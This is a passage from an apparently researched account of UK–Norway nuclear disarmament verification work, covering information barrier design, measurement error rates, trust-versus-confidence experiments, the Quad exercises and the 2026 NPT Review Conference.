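Kütt and Glaser (2019) describe the later, plutonium-measuring version in more detail in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*. The team built all the modules itself from commercially available parts. An 8-bit microcontroller, the ATmega2560, processes the data at 16 megahertz. It runs only the team's own software, without a general-purpose operating system, which spares both sides from examining a large amount of code that neither wrote.

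The modular design also allowed inspectors to ask the host to replace any module with a spare before a measurement, then take the original away and examine it thoroughly. This works like the random selection of seals in December 2010 and has the same weakness, because inspectors do not examine the module that takes the measurement.

Norway and the United Kingdom thought that, after a measurement, the inspectors could examine every module except the one that processes the data. The host has good reason to withhold that module, since it has held the spectrum and might retain traces of it. But it is also the most important module, because it determines the colour of the light. The inspectors can check the power supply and the display afterwards, but for the data-processing module they have to rely on what they saw before the measurement.

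Both sides could reduce this gap by having enough identical spares and watching the chosen unit continuously, but in 2010 they had not managed to watch even a few seals continuously.

### Two versions of the software

The engineers wrote one version of the software in Ada, a high-level language common in safety-critical systems, and another in assembly code, which is close to the processor's own instructions. Both perform the same mathematical analysis. The team wanted to know whether one would be easier to authenticate.

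A reviewer can read an Ada program and recognise the steps of the calculation, so a mistake or a suspicious extra line is fairly easy to spot. But the processor runs binary code, which a program called a compiler produces from the Ada text. The compiler may rearrange the program considerably, so a reviewer who approves the Ada text also has to trust the compiler or check its output.

Assembly code leaves much less to take on trust, because each line usually corresponds to one instruction in the binary. An inspector could read the contents of the chip and match them against the approved listing almost line by line. But the listing is long and tedious, and it takes a specialist to recognize that a page of instructions fits a peak. Norway and the United Kingdom did not say in their 2015 paper which kind of code was better.

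Engineers can also check the two versions by running the same recorded data through both and comparing the results. This will probably reveal a programming error in one version, but not an error in the mathematics, which would produce the same wrong answer in both.

Evans (2015) took the question further in *Software Development and Authentication for Arms Control Information Barriers* with formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Such a proof can cover every input the specification allows, not only those that somebody thought to test. Evans cites a book on SPARK, a restricted form of Ada for programs that need this kind of assurance.

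Proof suits a program this small, and both sides could check the proof without revealing a secret. But it would show only that the program does what the specification requires, so it would not catch a poor formula in the specification. Someone would also still have to establish that the chip in the box contains the proved program.

### Cobalt, Dounreay and the standard samples

The UK and Norway each built a prototype from the joint design. This was a useful test of the specification, which had to be clear for two teams to build working copies of the same device. They tested both prototypes under an agreed programme in May and June 2009, shortly before the inspectors used them on the mock bomb.

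Those prototypes tested only for cobalt-60, which stood in for weapons-grade plutonium. The detector, the electronics and the procedure for using them were real, but the test was much simpler than one an inspector would need for a weapon. Mykkeltveit (2012), in *Semiannual Technical Summary*, acknowledged that confirming the presence of weapons-grade plutonium would not be enough to assure inspectors that the host had not cheated. The next planned steps were to check the grade of the material and whether it met a minimum mass.

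Starting with cobalt let the partners agree on a circuit board before they had to settle what they could tell each other about plutonium. It also took longer, and five years passed between the start of the project and its published tests on plutonium.

The plutonium measurements took place in autumn 2012 at Dounreay, a licensed nuclear site in Scotland. The team measured samples of several hundred grams each, with a range of isotopic ratios. Norway and the United Kingdom report that Euratom inspectors attended, but not that they assessed the device. Afterwards the engineers changed the analysis to make the calculated ratios more accurate.

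In 2014 they tried the improved analysis on internationally recognised standard samples of plutonium, again with a useful range of ratios. Specialists had independently established the composition of these standards, so the team could check each reading more reliably than at Dounreay. The test also used different samples from those that had prompted the changes.

By 2015 the device could confirm in a laboratory that a sample contained weapons-grade plutonium, meaning plutonium with more than a set fraction of plutonium-239. Norway and the United Kingdom had used the results to work out how often it would wrongly pass or fail an item in laboratory conditions. They did not print those rates in their working paper. They promised a series of detailed technical reports later that year on the design, the analysis and the problems of using the device in practice.

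By 2019 the project had published much of the design on its website, including the algorithm, the software and the circuit diagrams, according to Kütt and Glaser. This is unusual in the field, where parts of the data-processing hardware are often proprietary. It allows a country with no connection to the project to build a copy or look for faults. But the error rates matter most to anyone deciding how far to rely on a green light.

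### What a light is worth depends on the errors

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the two sides set the limit on the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 at 0.10, and the device's readings scatter around the true value with a standard error of 0.02. If the scatter follows the normal bell curve, the chance that an item passes is

P(pass) = Φ((L − r) / σ)

where L is the limit, r is the item's true ratio, σ is the error, and Φ gives the share of the bell curve that lies below a given point.

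An item with a true ratio of 0.06 is two standard errors below the limit, so it passes about 98 per cent of the time (Φ(2) = 0.977) and wrongly fails the other 2 per cent. An item at 0.12 should fail, but it is only one standard error above the limit, so it wrongly passes about 16 per cent of the time (Φ(−1) = 0.159). Errors matter mainly for items close to the limit, since power-reactor plutonium, with a ratio of 0.41, is more than 15 standard errors above it and would practically never pass.

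The table shows what happens to the same two items when the limit or the error changes.

| Limit and error | Item at 0.06 wrongly fails | Item at 0.12 wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|
| Limit 0.10, error 0.02 | 2% | 16% |
| Limit 0.08, error 0.02 | 16% | 2% |
| Limit 0.10, error 0.01 | Under 0.01% | 2% |
| Limit 0.10, error 0.02, all readings 0.02 too low | 0.1% | 50% |

Lowering the limit to 0.08 moves the risk from the inspector to the host, so the limit is a matter for negotiation as well as physics. A smaller error helps both sides, and counting for longer is the straightforward way to achieve it. Quadrupling the number of counts halves the random part of the error.

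Inspectors may not have enough time for this, however. Kütt and Glaser estimate that measurements of this type take several hours, compared with a few minutes for devices that match an item against a template. In December 2010 Luvania's inspectors had only 75 minutes per visit, including time to change clothes.

Counting for longer does not reduce an error that shifts every reading in the same direction, as in the last row of the table. The item at 0.12 passes half the time in that row, and would still do so however long the inspectors counted.

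Small error rates also add up over a disarmament programme. If Torland honestly presented ten bombs at 0.06, the chance of at least one wrong red light would be 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or about 21 per cent. The two sides would need a rule for handling a red light, and the obvious one is to measure again and accept the item if it passes the second time. An honest item would then fail only about once in 2,000 cases. But the item at 0.12 would also get a second attempt, which would raise its chance of passing from 16 to 29 per cent.

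The chance that a red light is a false alarm depends on the mix of items inspected as well as on the device's error rates. Suppose inspectors measure 100 containers, of which 99 hold material at 0.06 and one holds material at 0.12. On average they would see about three red lights, and roughly three in four of these would be false alarms. If ten of the 100 containers held material at 0.12, only about one red light in five would be false, with the same device and error rates.

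Norway and the United Kingdom wrote that interpreting a result from an item of unknown composition was more important than the laboratory error rates. Laboratory tests can establish how often a known sample passes, but inspectors do not know what is in the container. To infer its contents from the indicator light, they also need some idea of what the host might plausibly have put there, which comes from the rest of the inspection.

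### What the Norwegian re-analyses found

Norwegian researchers Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) later applied the published algorithm to gamma-ray data that the project had collected from plutonium samples during development. Their paper, *Investigating the method of UK*, focused on the isotopic ratio. Their preliminary results showed a few discrepancies in how the software fits peaks, and they concluded that its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation.

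The two faults are closely related. A peak in a gamma-ray spectrum sits on a background of other counts, some from the same object and some from the surroundings. To find the size of the peak, the software has to estimate this background and subtract it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plutonium-240 peak contains 1,000 counts on top of a background of 9,000. If the software underestimates the background by 1 per cent, it wrongly adds 90 counts to the peak, an error of 9 per cent. A true ratio of 0.095 would then come out as about 0.104, above a limit of 0.10. The same error would recur in every measurement made under the same conditions.

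This is hard to notice on a laboratory bench, where the background is usually low and stable. In a weapons store, other radioactive items may be nearby, and the host may refuse to let inspectors take background readings, as Torland did. Reistad and colleagues also examined how other radioactive sources, whether present by accident or on purpose, could distort the result. Inspectors would therefore need to sweep the room before relying on the barrier. The teams had done such a sweep in June 2009, though for a simpler reason.

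Two of the four researchers had helped to write up the initiative's 2010 exercise, and three worked at IFE or the radiation authority, both of which had taken part in the project from the start. If anything, these ties make their criticism more convincing, since they had little to gain from finding fault. Their criticism is also one of the clearest benefits of publishing the algorithm.

In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021) tried the method on used reactor fuel. As a reactor runs, plutonium builds up in its uranium fuel alongside many other radioactive products, so the algorithm had to find the plutonium peaks against a relatively high background. The researchers also analysed the data with PC-FRAM, an established code for measuring the isotopic composition of nuclear material, and compared the results.

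The two methods agreed well. Syed and colleagues attributed the remaining discrepancies to the other radioactive isotopes in the fuel and to the different parts of the spectrum that the analyses used. They hoped the results would help deal with attempts to make the barrier give a false result by the same means.

An algorithm simple enough for an 8-bit chip gave much the same answers as specialist software, on material that was not chosen to be easy to analyse. This is encouraging evidence about the mathematics, but weaker evidence about the device. Any fault in the data would affect both codes, and good agreement on a ratio does not by itself show how often the device would show the wrong light near a limit. Fuel assemblies also differ from a warhead in a closed container of unknown construction.

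The studies support one of the initiative's wider claims. Norwegian scientists could test and criticise a disarmament instrument using reactor fuel, plutonium samples and a published algorithm, without needing information about a weapon. Norway and the United Kingdom had suggested in 2015 that methods for authenticating hardware and software were a subject that states without nuclear weapons could work on safely.

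### No mass, an exposed cable and an unsolved check

The partners had planned in 2012 to add a mass test, but the device they described in 2015 measured only the isotopic ratio. A green light shows that the container holds some weapons-grade plutonium, but not whether there is enough for a weapon. The device also cannot be used to check a weapon made with highly enriched uranium instead.

Part of the obstacle is political, because a mass test requires a declared mass and a host may consider even a minimum figure too revealing. The rest is physical, because plutonium is so dense that it absorbs most of its own gamma rays, and those that reach a detector come mainly from the outer layer. Neutrons escape much more easily, so designers who want to measure mass usually add a neutron detector.

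The American system built to support the Trilateral Initiative combined a high-resolution gamma-ray detector with a neutron multiplicity counter, which registers neutrons that arrive almost together because they come from the same fission (MacArthur 2001). The neutron count and the isotopic ratio from the gamma rays together allow an estimate of the total plutonium mass. Kütt and Glaser report that the system measured six attributes, twice as many as the initiative had chosen for plutonium, and needed five computers.

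Each of those computers would have to satisfy both sides. Padilla and colleagues argue that more intrusive inspection technology needs more complex hardware, which is harder to authenticate and certify. The UK and Norway ended up with a very simple design that used one small processor and one ratio. That was a sensible choice for a study of trust, but it would leave a large question open in an inspection.

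The connection between the detector and the electronic unit is another weak point. The detector is a separate instrument that plugs into the unit, and the signal between them has not yet passed through the barrier. Reistad's diagram labels this signal as a mixture of classified and unclassified information. Someone could record it, which would worry a host, or alter it, which would worry an inspector, without touching the electronics that the two sides had carefully examined.

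Norway and the United Kingdom's account of the 2009 prototypes covers checks on the modules but describes no protection for this link. Engineers can guard a cable with, for example, a sealed enclosure around the whole system or a detector that authenticates its own data, but each adds something else that both sides must inspect.

The project explored equipment authentication in detail but did not solve it. Norway and the United Kingdom called the problem complex because both sides have to approve the equipment and then monitor it continuously, and both tasks are elaborate and slow. They added that nobody can settle the risks without considering the inspection procedures. For example, equipment that stays in a sealed room between measurements needs different safeguards from equipment that the host carries in each morning.

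Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that some thirty years of research had not produced a system that both reassured a host enough to use it on classified items and gave an inspector high confidence in the result. They blame a lack of trust in the electronics. They consider the UK–Norway barrier one of the more open designs, but still group it with devices that rely on relatively complex hardware or software.

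They built their own barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, because its processor is so old that nobody could have tampered with it for this purpose. The processor, a 6502, has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and enthusiasts have mapped its complete circuit from photographs. The machine compares an item with a template in two to three minutes.

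The argument for an old chip is strong, since its makers could hardly have planned a hidden switch for an instrument that did not yet exist. The prototype's disadvantage is that its template, unlike a ratio test, requires a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. Also, manufacturers still make the 6502, so an inspector would have to establish that the chip in the machine was forty years old.

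## Experiments on trust and confidence, 2011 to 2017

After the first three exercises, nobody could say how much evidence, such as a green light or an intact seal, an inspector needed to believe the host. The British inspectors had reported high confidence in 2009 and the Norwegian inspectors low confidence in 2010, but they had no shared definition of confidence. Norway and the United Kingdom later set out the remaining questions: what "high confidence" means when the host controls nearly everything the inspectors see, how inspectors gain or lose it, how anyone could measure it, and how much would be enough to verify that a warhead is gone.

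### The London workshop

The two governments discussed these problems with other countries at a workshop in London from 7 to 9 December 2011. Twelve non-nuclear-weapon states sent delegates, some of whom had worked on arms control inspections or nuclear safeguards. The United States also attended, to share its experience of verification research.

The UK-Norway Initiative's report on the workshop says that inspectors cannot be completely certain while secrecy and non-proliferation limit what they may see. The delegates therefore discussed the question "how much confidence is enough?" The report records no answer but describes a layered approach, in which inspectors reach an overall judgement from many partial checks rather than from one decisive test.

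Suppose an inspector relies on five independent layers of checks, each with a 40 per cent chance of revealing a swapped pit. The chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. But if the host can defeat all five with the same trick, they are no better than one check. In June 2009 Torland had supplied both the seals and the equipment used in the secure area, so Luvania's layers were not fully independent.

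Delegates also suggested that inspectors would gain more confidence from a regime that covered more of a weapon's life than just its dismantlement. They noted that declarations are easier to believe when a host is open about its whole stockpile. The earlier exercises had offered little such context. Norway and the United Kingdom later acknowledged that inspectors had struggled to work out what they needed from one building without knowing more about the weapons complex around it.

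Several delegations thought that no regime would be credible internationally unless non-nuclear-weapon states took part. Delegates also recognised that actively involving these states in inspections would bring "both benefits and risks", though the report does not name the risks. The most obvious is that with each additional inspecting country, more people might learn proliferative information. Inspectors from several countries might also disagree about what the evidence shows. Delegates discussed whether a third party, such as a non-governmental organisation, could help with inspections, but reached no conclusion.

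Delegates widely agreed that equipment both sides could trust still needed major development. They were a self-selected group, since the organisers had invited only countries that had already shown an interest in the project. The organisers also wrote the report, but it acknowledges how little anyone knew about confidence, and says that defining it, measuring it and deciding how much is sufficient all needed much more thought. Delegates thought academics could make a significant contribution, and Norway and the United Kingdom went on to study the subject with King's College London.

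### What the two words mean

The King's researchers defined confidence as a judgement based on evidence, and trust as "positive expectations about another's motives and intentions" towards oneself, and either can exist without the other.

Suppose Torland and Luvania are old allies, and Luvania's inspectors are sure that Torland wants to disarm. Torland dismantles a bomb in a building the inspectors cannot enter, then shows them a sealed box. The inspectors trust Torland, but they have little basis for confidence because they cannot tell whether Torland kept the pit.

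Now suppose the two countries are rivals. The inspectors have searched the room, watched its only door continuously, and measured everything that came out. They may believe that Torland would cheat if it could, and still be confident that it did not cheat in that room.

Norway and the United Kingdom draw the same distinction but use "confidence" slightly more narrowly, to mean a state's confidence in its own ability to detect that another state has changed its behaviour. The King's definition also covers a judgement that the other state has complied. For example, an inspector with excellent detectors can be confident of catching a cheat, but lose all confidence in the host's compliance when the detectors indicate cheating.

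King's also describes confidence as what one *knows* to be true. That is too strong for an inspection, because a team can weigh its evidence carefully and still be wrong.

### Students as inspectors

The first student exercises were mainly educational. In June 2011 the University of Oslo and King's ran a simulation at IFE, one of the Norwegian institutes in the project, based on a simplified version of the UK–Norway scenario. They planned another for June 2012, along with one for the University of Hamburg, and Norway's foreign ministry paid for both. The University of Oslo's *Capacity building and education in nuclear disarmament* (2012) quotes the VERTIC observers' remark that the human factor was still "a largely unexplored aspect of arms control monitoring".

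King's, Norway and the UK began a new series of exercises in 2013 that was also designed for research. They had held six in Norway by April 2015, with students from universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, the UK and the US. Reistad counted eight by November 2016.

With students instead of professional inspectors, organisers could bring in new groups from several countries and repeat an exercise, which the two governments had not managed with their own staff.

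The organisers kept much of the setting fixed. Before each exercise, the students attended lectures on warhead verification and received background documents and a mission briefing. The organisers also defined the treaty's aims, the inspection procedures, the managed-access rules and each side's rights in advance. Confusion over such matters had affected the inspections in 2008 and 2010, so removing it made other influences easier to see.

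The researchers controlled technical information, which bears on confidence, and human factors, which bear on trust, and observed how each affected the students' overall assessment. Norway and the United Kingdom do not list how these two influences were set in each exercise. One way to separate them would be to give two teams identical readings but assign one a helpful host and the other an evasive one.

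The researchers gathered data through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and observation, and asked the students for feedback while they were still playing their roles. This feedback is particularly useful because people who know how an inspection ended may misremember how sure they felt halfway through.

Sahling (2014), in *Seminar on disarmament in Oslo*, describes one of these exercises from the University of Hamburg's side. In the scenario, an emergency had interrupted camera surveillance at a site storing nuclear weapon components. The students had to establish that nothing illegal had happened during the interruption and that every component was in its proper place. They negotiated for access with British and Norwegian experts, who played the site's operators, and also used these conversations to try to reconstruct what had happened.

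A Scotland Yard detective lectured on investigative methods, as did a former inspector from UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that investigated Iraq's weapons programmes in the 1990s. Their experience was relevant because the task was more like a criminal investigation than a radiation measurement.

The blackout was a good way to study trust because the students could establish only part of what had happened by taking measurements afterwards. If every component was in place, they could rule out that one had been stolen and not returned. But they could not see what had happened in the room during the blackout, so they had to decide how far to believe the operators about anything that had left no trace.

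### What the King's researchers found

The project's results appeared in conference papers and a book. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) drew on six "tightly-controlled" simulations with participants from the six countries. Elbahtimy, Bowen and Moran presented further findings from what they described as a two-year project in *Trust and the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2017). Bowen, Elbahtimy, Hobbs and Moran published the book, *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, with Palgrave Macmillan in 2018.

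Brunts (2020), reviewing the book for the scholarly network H-Net, describes a scenario much like the one in Sahling's account. Inspectors visited a dismantlement facility where something had broken the chain of custody under an existing verification regime. They discussed the cause with their hosts and negotiated whether they could accept the break.

The researchers concluded that trust plays a "subtle but powerful role" in verification. They explained that inspectors, whose access is limited, have to judge steps they did not observe, and that their view of the host's intentions influences those judgements. Two teams with the same seals and readings could therefore reach different conclusions about the same break in custody.

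The researchers also thought it "reductive, and even dangerous" to treat verification as purely technical. This could be a warning to inspectors that their feelings about a host may affect a judgement they believe to be objective, or advice to rely on trust where the evidence is insufficient. The first reading is much easier to defend, because the simulations can show that trust influences a verdict, but that influence does not make the verdict more accurate.

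Allen and colleagues describe their data as qualitative. Such data are good for tracing how a suspicion or a friendly conversation affected someone's reasoning, but less suited to measuring how often trust changes a verdict, or by how much.

### How far the results apply to real inspections

Students have less at stake than inspectors, who may let a state keep a nuclear weapon if they wrongly accept a host's explanation. Students may also worry less about being fooled than the British players did.

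The students were also questioning hosts who were experts and knew far more about the subject, so they may have deferred to them in a way that professional inspectors would not. But an inspector from a non-nuclear-weapon state would also know less about warheads than the host, so some of this deference could occur in a real inspection.

The number of exercises limits what the researchers could conclude from comparisons. Suppose each of six exercises produced one verdict, with a helpful host in three and an evasive host in the other three. The clearest result would be that all three teams with a helpful host reported more confidence than any team with an evasive one. There are C(6,3) = 20 ways to divide six ranked results into two groups of three, so chance alone would produce this pattern one time in 20. Any less clear result would be weaker evidence. Differences in nationality, academic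 background and personality would complicate the comparison further.

The researchers did not consider their conclusions exhaustive and, according to Brunts, called for more work on adversarial relationships and on scenarios that allow for deception. This is the most important gap, because verification exists largely to deal with a host that might deceive. Brunts expects human factors to matter far more between adversaries. That is plausible, but they could also matter differently, because inspectors who expect lies may give little weight to what the host tells them.

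King's brought academic expertise to the project, but the research was not fully independent of the organisations involved. Allen worked at AWE and Reistad at IFE. Elbahtimy had worked at VERTIC and helped to write its observers' report on the 2008 and 2009 exercises. These ties gave the researchers access and experience. Their finding that trust can distort a verdict is not favourable to the earlier exercises, but it would still be valuable for an outside team to repeat the study.

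The researchers' distinction helps explain a danger that Norway and the United Kingdom identified in 2015. Inspectors and hosts who get to know each other may mistake the trust they have built for confidence in the process. The inspectors can then feel surer after a week even though they have learned very little about the warhead.

Norway and the United Kingdom also saw a legitimate use for familiarity, because an inspector who knows a site's routine can notice a departure from it. If staff always move a container at nine and one day ask to wait until noon, the inspector has a reason to ask questions. The two governments recommend a structured approach in which inspectors try to show that the host's declaration is the only plausible explanation for what they have observed. This approach uses the host's information without assuming that the host is honest, but the host may have to supply a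 great deal of it.

To find out whether confidence is justified, researchers would need to compare it with the truth. British and American scientists did something like this with radiation measurements in June 2005 at Lawrence Livermore, the American weapons laboratory. The National Nuclear Security Administration reports that the scientists measured a series of objects and discussed what they could conclude about each. They then received a set of declarations and agreed whether their results were consistent with each one, inconsistent with it, or inconclusive. They discussed what the objects were only after making these judgments.

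A similar experiment on inspectors could include some dishonest hosts, as Field Test 34 did, and record how sure each team was before telling it whether its host had been honest. If teams that reported "high confidence" were right no more often than the rest, the phrase would be of little use in an inspection report.

### Mistrust between allies

The British–American exercise of 2010 and 2011 involved professionals, real fissile material and much longer preparation. The United States played a fictional country called Tachonia, and Britain played one called Avalonia (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*). They negotiated which radiation detectors and chain-of-custody equipment to use, and then the procedures for using them.

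The negotiations took place over the 18 months before the monitored dismantlement. They included a familiarisation visit, and joint working groups assessed the custody and measurement techniques. In November 2011, American monitors followed an Avalonian warhead, a detailed mock-up with simulated high explosive, through dismantlement at Burghfield, AWE's warhead plant.

The teams controlled the dismantlement area with what they called a *room within a room*, a boundary around the work made up of cameras, tamper-indicating panels, seals, unique identifiers and radiation portals, which detect radioactive material passing through an exit. The system was meant to show that nobody had diverted or substituted the fissile material. It also addressed a weakness of the June 2009 exercise, in which Luvania had relied on many seals stuck to walls and doors. Tanner, Benz and colleagues (2014), in *The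 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement*, report general agreement that the approach was effective, though its individual technologies needed further development.

Despite these preparations, the two sides disagreed about who should have a say in checking the equipment, a familiar conflict between authentication and certification. The Federation of American Scientists concluded from Hauck and Russell's account that confidence in the process "could be easily disrupted".

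In the King's terminology, the dispute mainly disrupted trust, because the hosts came to doubt the monitors' motives. Nothing in this account indicates that the seals or detectors became less reliable. But hosts who distrust the monitors may be less willing to grant requests for additional access, which can leave the monitors with less evidence.

The dispute also shows that the hosts' trust in the inspectors matters, whereas the student exercises focused on how inspectors judge a host.

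Britain and the United States had long shared nuclear secrets, so their teams had unusually good reasons to trust each other. Yet in their first joint exercise, at Burghfield in 2002, minor issues had also escalated into disagreement and mistrust before the teams began to compromise. Good relations between governments evidently do not prevent friction between host and inspector. Some of the suspicion may have been acting, since the players had roles to defend, but hosts in a real inspection would also want a say in checking the equipment.

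The National Nuclear Security Administration considers the exercise evidence that countries can collaborate successfully on sensitive verification work, so "easily disrupted" should not be taken to mean that the exercise failed. The exercise supports the King's finding that human relationships affect an inspection. It adds little about the size of the effect, because it was a single exercise with no comparison group in which the monitors had welcomed the hosts' involvement.

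### Can verification do without trust?

Norway and the United Kingdom conclude from their work that a regime for verifying warhead dismantlement must be able to produce high confidence regardless of how much the parties trust each other.

This is desirable because a treaty may last for decades, during which governments and alliances change. Its members will also trust the host to different degrees, and evidence that persuades only those who trust the host will do little to resolve the others' doubts.

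A simple calculation shows how difficult the requirement is to meet. Let p be the chance of cheating that an inspector assumes before a visit, so that a high p means low trust. Let d be the chance that the inspection would detect cheating, and suppose that it never wrongly accuses an honest host. The inspector finds nothing either because the host is honest, with probability 1 − p, or because it cheated and escaped detection, with probability p(1 − d). After a visit that finds nothing, the chance that the host cheated is therefore

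p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The table gives the result for three levels of trust and three invented detection rates. The lowest rate, 4 per cent, matches the figure for Field Test 34.

| Chance of cheating assumed beforehand | After a clean inspection, d = 4% | d = 50% | d = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (high trust) | 5% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 49% | 33% | 5% |
| 90% (low trust) | 90% | 82% | 31% |

A trusting inspector with a very poor method and a doubtful inspector with a very good one can both conclude that there is a 5 per cent chance the host cheated, and both might report "high confidence". But the first inspector held almost the same view before the visit, while the second changed their view because of the evidence. If the first inspector's government later falls out with the host, the clean inspection will hardly help.

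If an inspection with a 95 per cent detection rate finds no cheating, a very suspicious inspector will still see a 31 per cent chance that the host cheated. Reducing that to 5 per cent would require a detection rate of about 99.4 per cent. No verification regime can therefore be guaranteed to convince every state that a host has complied, because any imperfect inspection will leave a sufficiently suspicious state unconvinced.

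The requirement makes more sense if "confidence" means the ability to detect cheating, which is how Norway and the United Kingdom use the word. States can aim for a high detection rate without first agreeing on how far they trust each other. The rate they need depends partly on how much an undetected violation would matter. One hidden warhead matters less if the host openly keeps 200 than if it claims to have none.

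In practice, however, trust also affects the detection rate. Friendly inspectors may search less thoroughly, and wary hosts may restrict searches. Inspectors also can't treat every refusal as a sign of cheating. McNeill, Borgo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gameful Simulations for Exploring Nuclear Arms Control Treaty Verification* that even a state committed to compliance will probably want to disclose as little as possible.

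Physics also limits what inspectors can prove. The National Nuclear Security Administration explains that detecting fissile material in a container is fairly straightforward, but the lack of a signal does not prove that the container is empty, because shielding may block the radiation. To show that no fissile material has gone missing, inspectors can look for it everywhere else, but they then have to define and measure "everywhere". They could instead show directly that the final container holds all the material from the warhead, but the technology for that is not fully developed.

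The requirement is a sound goal for designers, but the measures Luvania used in June 2009 fell well short of it. Their d was close to zero against a convincing dummy, so the formula gives p. An inspector who arrived thinking there was an even chance of a dummy should have left thinking the same.

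## What the collaboration led to, and whether it served disarmament or reputation

The work with Norway grew into a partnership of four countries. After the 2015 NPT Review Conference ended without agreement, the UK hosted a first meeting with Norway, Sweden and the United States. The group became the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, or the Quad, and began to plan an exercise with two nuclear-weapon states and two non-nuclear-weapon states.

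### The 2017 exercise in Suffolk

Planning for the LETTERPRESS exercise took two years. In *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS*, Smartt lists five working groups, on management, the inspection protocol, the simulation, technology and training. In October 2017 the partners spent two weeks running the exercise at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in Suffolk. They used casings and containers from Britain's retired WE177 bomb and realistic handling procedures. Plant notes that the United States had never before done verification research with non-nuclear-weapon states.

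Several inspectors in June 2009 had said that their chain of custody began too late, at the dismantlement facility. According to Sweden's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018), a speech to NPT members, LETTERPRESS covered the earlier period between the military's removal of warheads from the field and their delivery for dismantlement. The players tested ways to keep custody of a warhead in storage and in transit, which Torland had refused to discuss in 2010.

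The scenario also included warheads that stayed in service, and the players compared these with the ones leaving service. This could help with the initialization problem, because a host that handed over dummies would have to make them match the weapons it still relied on. But the inspectors would need a way to compare the warheads without learning secrets, and LETTERPRESS involved no real warheads.

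Another task, which the 2009 scenario had left out, was to check whether the host had declared everything at the site. Inspectors can do this partly by sampling. If a base has 40 storage bays and the host has hidden a warhead in one of them, inspectors who open 10 at random have a one-in-four chance of finding it.

Benz, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation*, report that a multilateral inspection body succeeded in the exercise, and that both nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states were able to contribute. They had taken part in the Quad's work, and outsiders have had little material to check their judgement. In April 2018 the Quad was writing an evaluation report. Eighteen months later, Plant found that the partners had given only very general briefings and published no detailed account. The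 UK and Norway had been much more open about the faults of their own exercises in 2009 and 2010.

Plant also noticed that in 2016 the UK said the Quad would produce a model verification *protocol*, but by 2018 the group was promising model verification *strategies*. Treaty negotiators could copy a protocol almost clause by clause, whereas a strategy leaves the details open. He wonders whether the UK and the United States were more comfortable with the looser wording. His suspicion is reasonable, but he infers it from a single change of words, and it was Sweden that read out the new version.

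Because of the cost, he doubted that the partners would repeat the exercise and thought they might go no further than tabletop games. But the UK Government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025) records a second exercise, TYPEWRITER, which the Quad concluded in late 2024. This is almost certainly the one that DSA described that October, when about 40 people from the four countries met at Sandia and used a facility there to represent a plant that both makes and dismantles nuclear weapons.

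The Sandia exercise added continuous monitoring, which the players used to check that nobody was producing or maintaining weapons in secret. Earlier exercises had concentrated on individual inspections, but a state could dismantle warheads under inspection while building the same number elsewhere. Still, two exercises in seven years, with different scenarios, fall short of the repeatable training for arms control professionals that the partners had first proposed.

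### Does the UK–Norway Initiative still run?

The initiative is probably no longer running as a separate research programme. The partners finished the information barrier project in 2016, when they published its design. Plant expected in 2019 that Britain and Norway would continue their relationship through the Quad. In its 2025 draft report, the UK Government listed its current verification work as the Quad, the UN's expert groups, and the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a larger forum that the United States launched. The Government did not mention the bilateral initiative.

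The Norwegian side has carried on. All four institutes that took part at the start sent people to Sandia in 2024.

The two foreign ministries also still work together on *irreversibility*, the question of how to make it hard for a state that has disarmed to rearm. They submitted a joint paper on it to the 2022 NPT Review Conference because states had no agreed definition of the term. Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament 2025* (2025) lists annual dialogues that the two ministries supported from 2022 to 2025. In these dialogues, diplomats and experts hold discussions but don't build equipment or track a mock weapon.

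Norway has meanwhile joined Brazil, which is outside NATO, in sponsoring the UN General Assembly resolution *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024), which passed by 164 votes to one, with one abstention. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on setting up such a group and to hold three informal meetings, according to a joint submission by Brazil and Norway with the same title. In its reply, the UK Government wrote that a world without nuclear weapons would be impossible without effective verification.

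### Verification at the 2026 Review Conference

The 2026 conference ran from 27 April to 22 May and ended without an agreed document, like the two before it. Han Christian Kjølseth, delivering Norway's NPT statement in the committee on disarmament, asked states to prioritise verification, irreversibility and transparency. He announced that the new UN expert group would start work in January 2027.

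Kjølseth also claimed too much when he said that work on verification had shown "that progress on disarmament is possible". The exercises showed that states can make progress on inspection methods while their arsenals stay the same or grow, and he had begun by saying that stockpile reductions had stalled.

Britain's disarmament ambassador, David Riley, reported to parliamentarians a month after the conference. The All-Party Parliamentary Forum on Global Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Arms Control's *After the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a summary of that meeting, says the UK's aims included practical progress based on the same three principles. The UK had been ready to accept the conference president's final draft. A dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, and the American and Israeli attacks on the country, did much to prevent agreement. Speakers also pointed to rivalry between the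 major powers and the lack of progress on disarmament, and better seals and detectors would not have resolved any of these problems.

Riley said Britain had doubts about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons partly because, in his view, it does not adequately address practical questions such as verification. The objection has some force, since nobody can yet confirm that an object is a warhead without learning secrets about it. But a country can also use its expertise in verification to argue against a disarmament treaty, which is close to what sceptics of the British programme fear.

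### Did the research help disarmament?

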